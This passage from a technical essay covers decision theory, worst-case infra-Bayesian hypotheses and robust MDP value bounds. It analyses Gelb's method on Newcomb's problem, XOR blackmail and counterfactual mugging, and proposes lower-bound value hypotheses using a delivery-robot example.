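Each state in Gelb's hypothesis records a policy and the observations so far. Any policy may be recorded at the start of a round, and the agent assigns no probabilities to which one it is. If the agent's action agrees with the recorded policy, the rules of the problem determine what it sees next. If the action disagrees, that branch's probability disappears, which Gelb interprets as the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, and a branch whose probability has disappeared adds no loss.

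In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains $1 million or nothing and the transparent box contains $1,000. Let the loss be 0 for receiving $1 million and 1 for receiving $1,000. An agent that one-boxes has a loss of 0 if the recorded policy is one-boxing. Its loss is also 0 if the recorded policy is two-boxing, because that branch is contradictory. An agent that two-boxes has a worst-case loss of 1, so one-boxing is better. Gelb notes that the hypothesis is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which an agent finds the opaque box full if it one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. This is also the fixed value-equivalent model derived earlier for a predictor that is never wrong, so the two approaches agree about this problem.

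The same method gives the best policy in two harder problems:

- In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows about the termites and can predict the agent sends a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and it will not pay. An agent that pays on receiving the letter loses $10,990 on average, and one that refuses loses $10,000.
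- In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin. On heads it asks for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $4,950 on average, and one that doesn't gains nothing.

Neither evidential nor causal decision theory recommends paying the mugger. Evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news, recommends one-boxing but also recommends paying the blackmailer. Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action causes, recommends refusing the blackmailer but also recommends two-boxing.

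Gelb's method fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The best policy one-boxes on a full box and earns $1 million. But the worst case includes a recorded policy that differs from the best one only by two-boxing on a full box. Under that recorded policy the box is always empty, so the agent never sees a full box and never contradicts the record. The agent is therefore guaranteed only $1,000 whatever it plans to do with a full box, and has no reason under this hypothesis to plan to one-box.

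A condition called pseudocausality excludes such cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal. Gelb gives a theorem that, for pseudocausal problems, the best worst-case loss converges to the true best loss as the agent becomes more patient, and policies optimal in the limit for the hypothesis are also optimal in the limit for the problem.

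Adding a little noise fixes the transparent version. If the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to two-box, then each round in which the recorded policy wrongly has the agent two-boxing has a 1% chance of showing it a full box. One-boxing in that round contradicts the record. After 500 such rounds, the probability that no contradiction has occurred is below 1%, so a long run of empty boxes no longer determines the worst case. With enough rounds, the best policy includes one-boxing on a full box.

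The agent still needs a hypothesis that correctly describes how the predictor responds to each policy. A decision-aware model that takes the policy as an input has the same requirement, and the number of policies to consider grows just as quickly. Gelb's policies are deterministic, so to describe an agent that randomizes, a designer has to add random devices to the environment and let the agent choose among them.

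### Imprecise hypotheses about values

The two ideas could be combined in hypotheses that constrain only values and constrain them only from below. A standard equation from the study of robust decision processes shows why this is natural. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives it for problems with known rewards and a fixed number of steps, where h is the current step:

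V_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s, a) + min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × V_{h+1}(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed next-state distributions for the action at that step, and the sum runs over next states s′. The equation depends on the set only through the smallest expected value of the next state. Two sets that give the same minimum for the functions the planner uses lead to the same plan, just as two value-equivalent models do.

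For the delivery robot, the survival probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, those from 0.4 to 1, and the single probability 0.4 are all equivalent in this sense, because a full battery is worth more than a low one. A precise but pessimistic model would therefore be enough for planning, but not for learning. If the battery survives half of all deliveries, the data will eventually refute the precise model but not the sets.

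We can go further and drop the set. Appel and Kosoy already use hypotheses with one recommended action and one inequality per state, as a step in a proof. The following argument shows how an agent might use them directly with a discount factor. Suppose a function v and a policy π satisfy T_π v ≥ v in every state, where T_π is the true Bellman operator. The operator averages over next states, so applying it to both sides preserves the inequality:

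v ≤ T_π v ≤ T_π(T_π v) ≤ …

The sequence converges to the value function of π, so the policy is worth at least v from every state. With the recharging policy, v(full) = 6.49 and v(low) = 5.84, the original robot satisfies the inequality. The inequality also holds if deliveries on a full battery earn only 0.9 but the battery survives 60% of them, because the update for a full battery is then about 6.51, which is above 6.49. This is true even though that world violates the assumption that each such delivery earns 1.

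Such a hypothesis is easier to test than a decision-aware model that must be right about every policy, because it concerns only the actions the policy takes. If the true survival probability is 0.35, the average of the reward plus 0.9 times v at the next state is about 0.03 below 6.49. The robot could detect this from roughly 1,000 deliveries, which it makes anyway while it relies on the hypothesis. He et al. found that MuZero's model was least reliable about policies the agent wasn't following, which a planner has to compare.

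The difficulty is finding v. If v is too high, the hypothesis is false, and if it is too low, the guarantee is useless. A designer could train a value network in the usual way and subtract a safety margin, but no theorem determines how large the margin should be. The agent also has to choose among many such hypotheses, and for that it would also need the efficient learning algorithm that Appel and Kosoy lack.

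No published work appears to define value equivalence for credal sets or infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The closest work may be *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), which uses a Bayesian prior to choose the set of allowed distributions in a robust decision process. It optimizes the set's size and location and drops the usual requirement that the set be a confidence interval. The resulting policies have the same worst-case guarantees as those from earlier methods and are less conservative. This suggests that a designer can choose a set for its effect on the plan instead of its coverage of the truth, which is similar to the idea behind value equivalence.

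Researchers in the two areas also don't appear to have answered each other directly. The closest thing to an exchange is a passage in which Appel and Kosoy list assumptions that are often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. One of these, which they attribute to model-free methods, is that the value function belongs to a known family of functions. Decision-aware models assume that the class contains a model with the right values, which is similar enough for the criticism to apply. A defender could reply that the designer of an infra-Bayesian agent must also choose a class and hope that it contains something true and useful. The reply is fair, but it is easier for a hypothesis to give a valid lower bound on value, as infra-Bayesianism requires, than for a model to match the values.

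The combination would lose one advantage of credal sets, because v is tied to a particular reward. When the reward moves from lamp x to lamp y, a credal set over the two lamps remains true and the agent can compute new guarantees from it, but an inequality about x contains no information about y.
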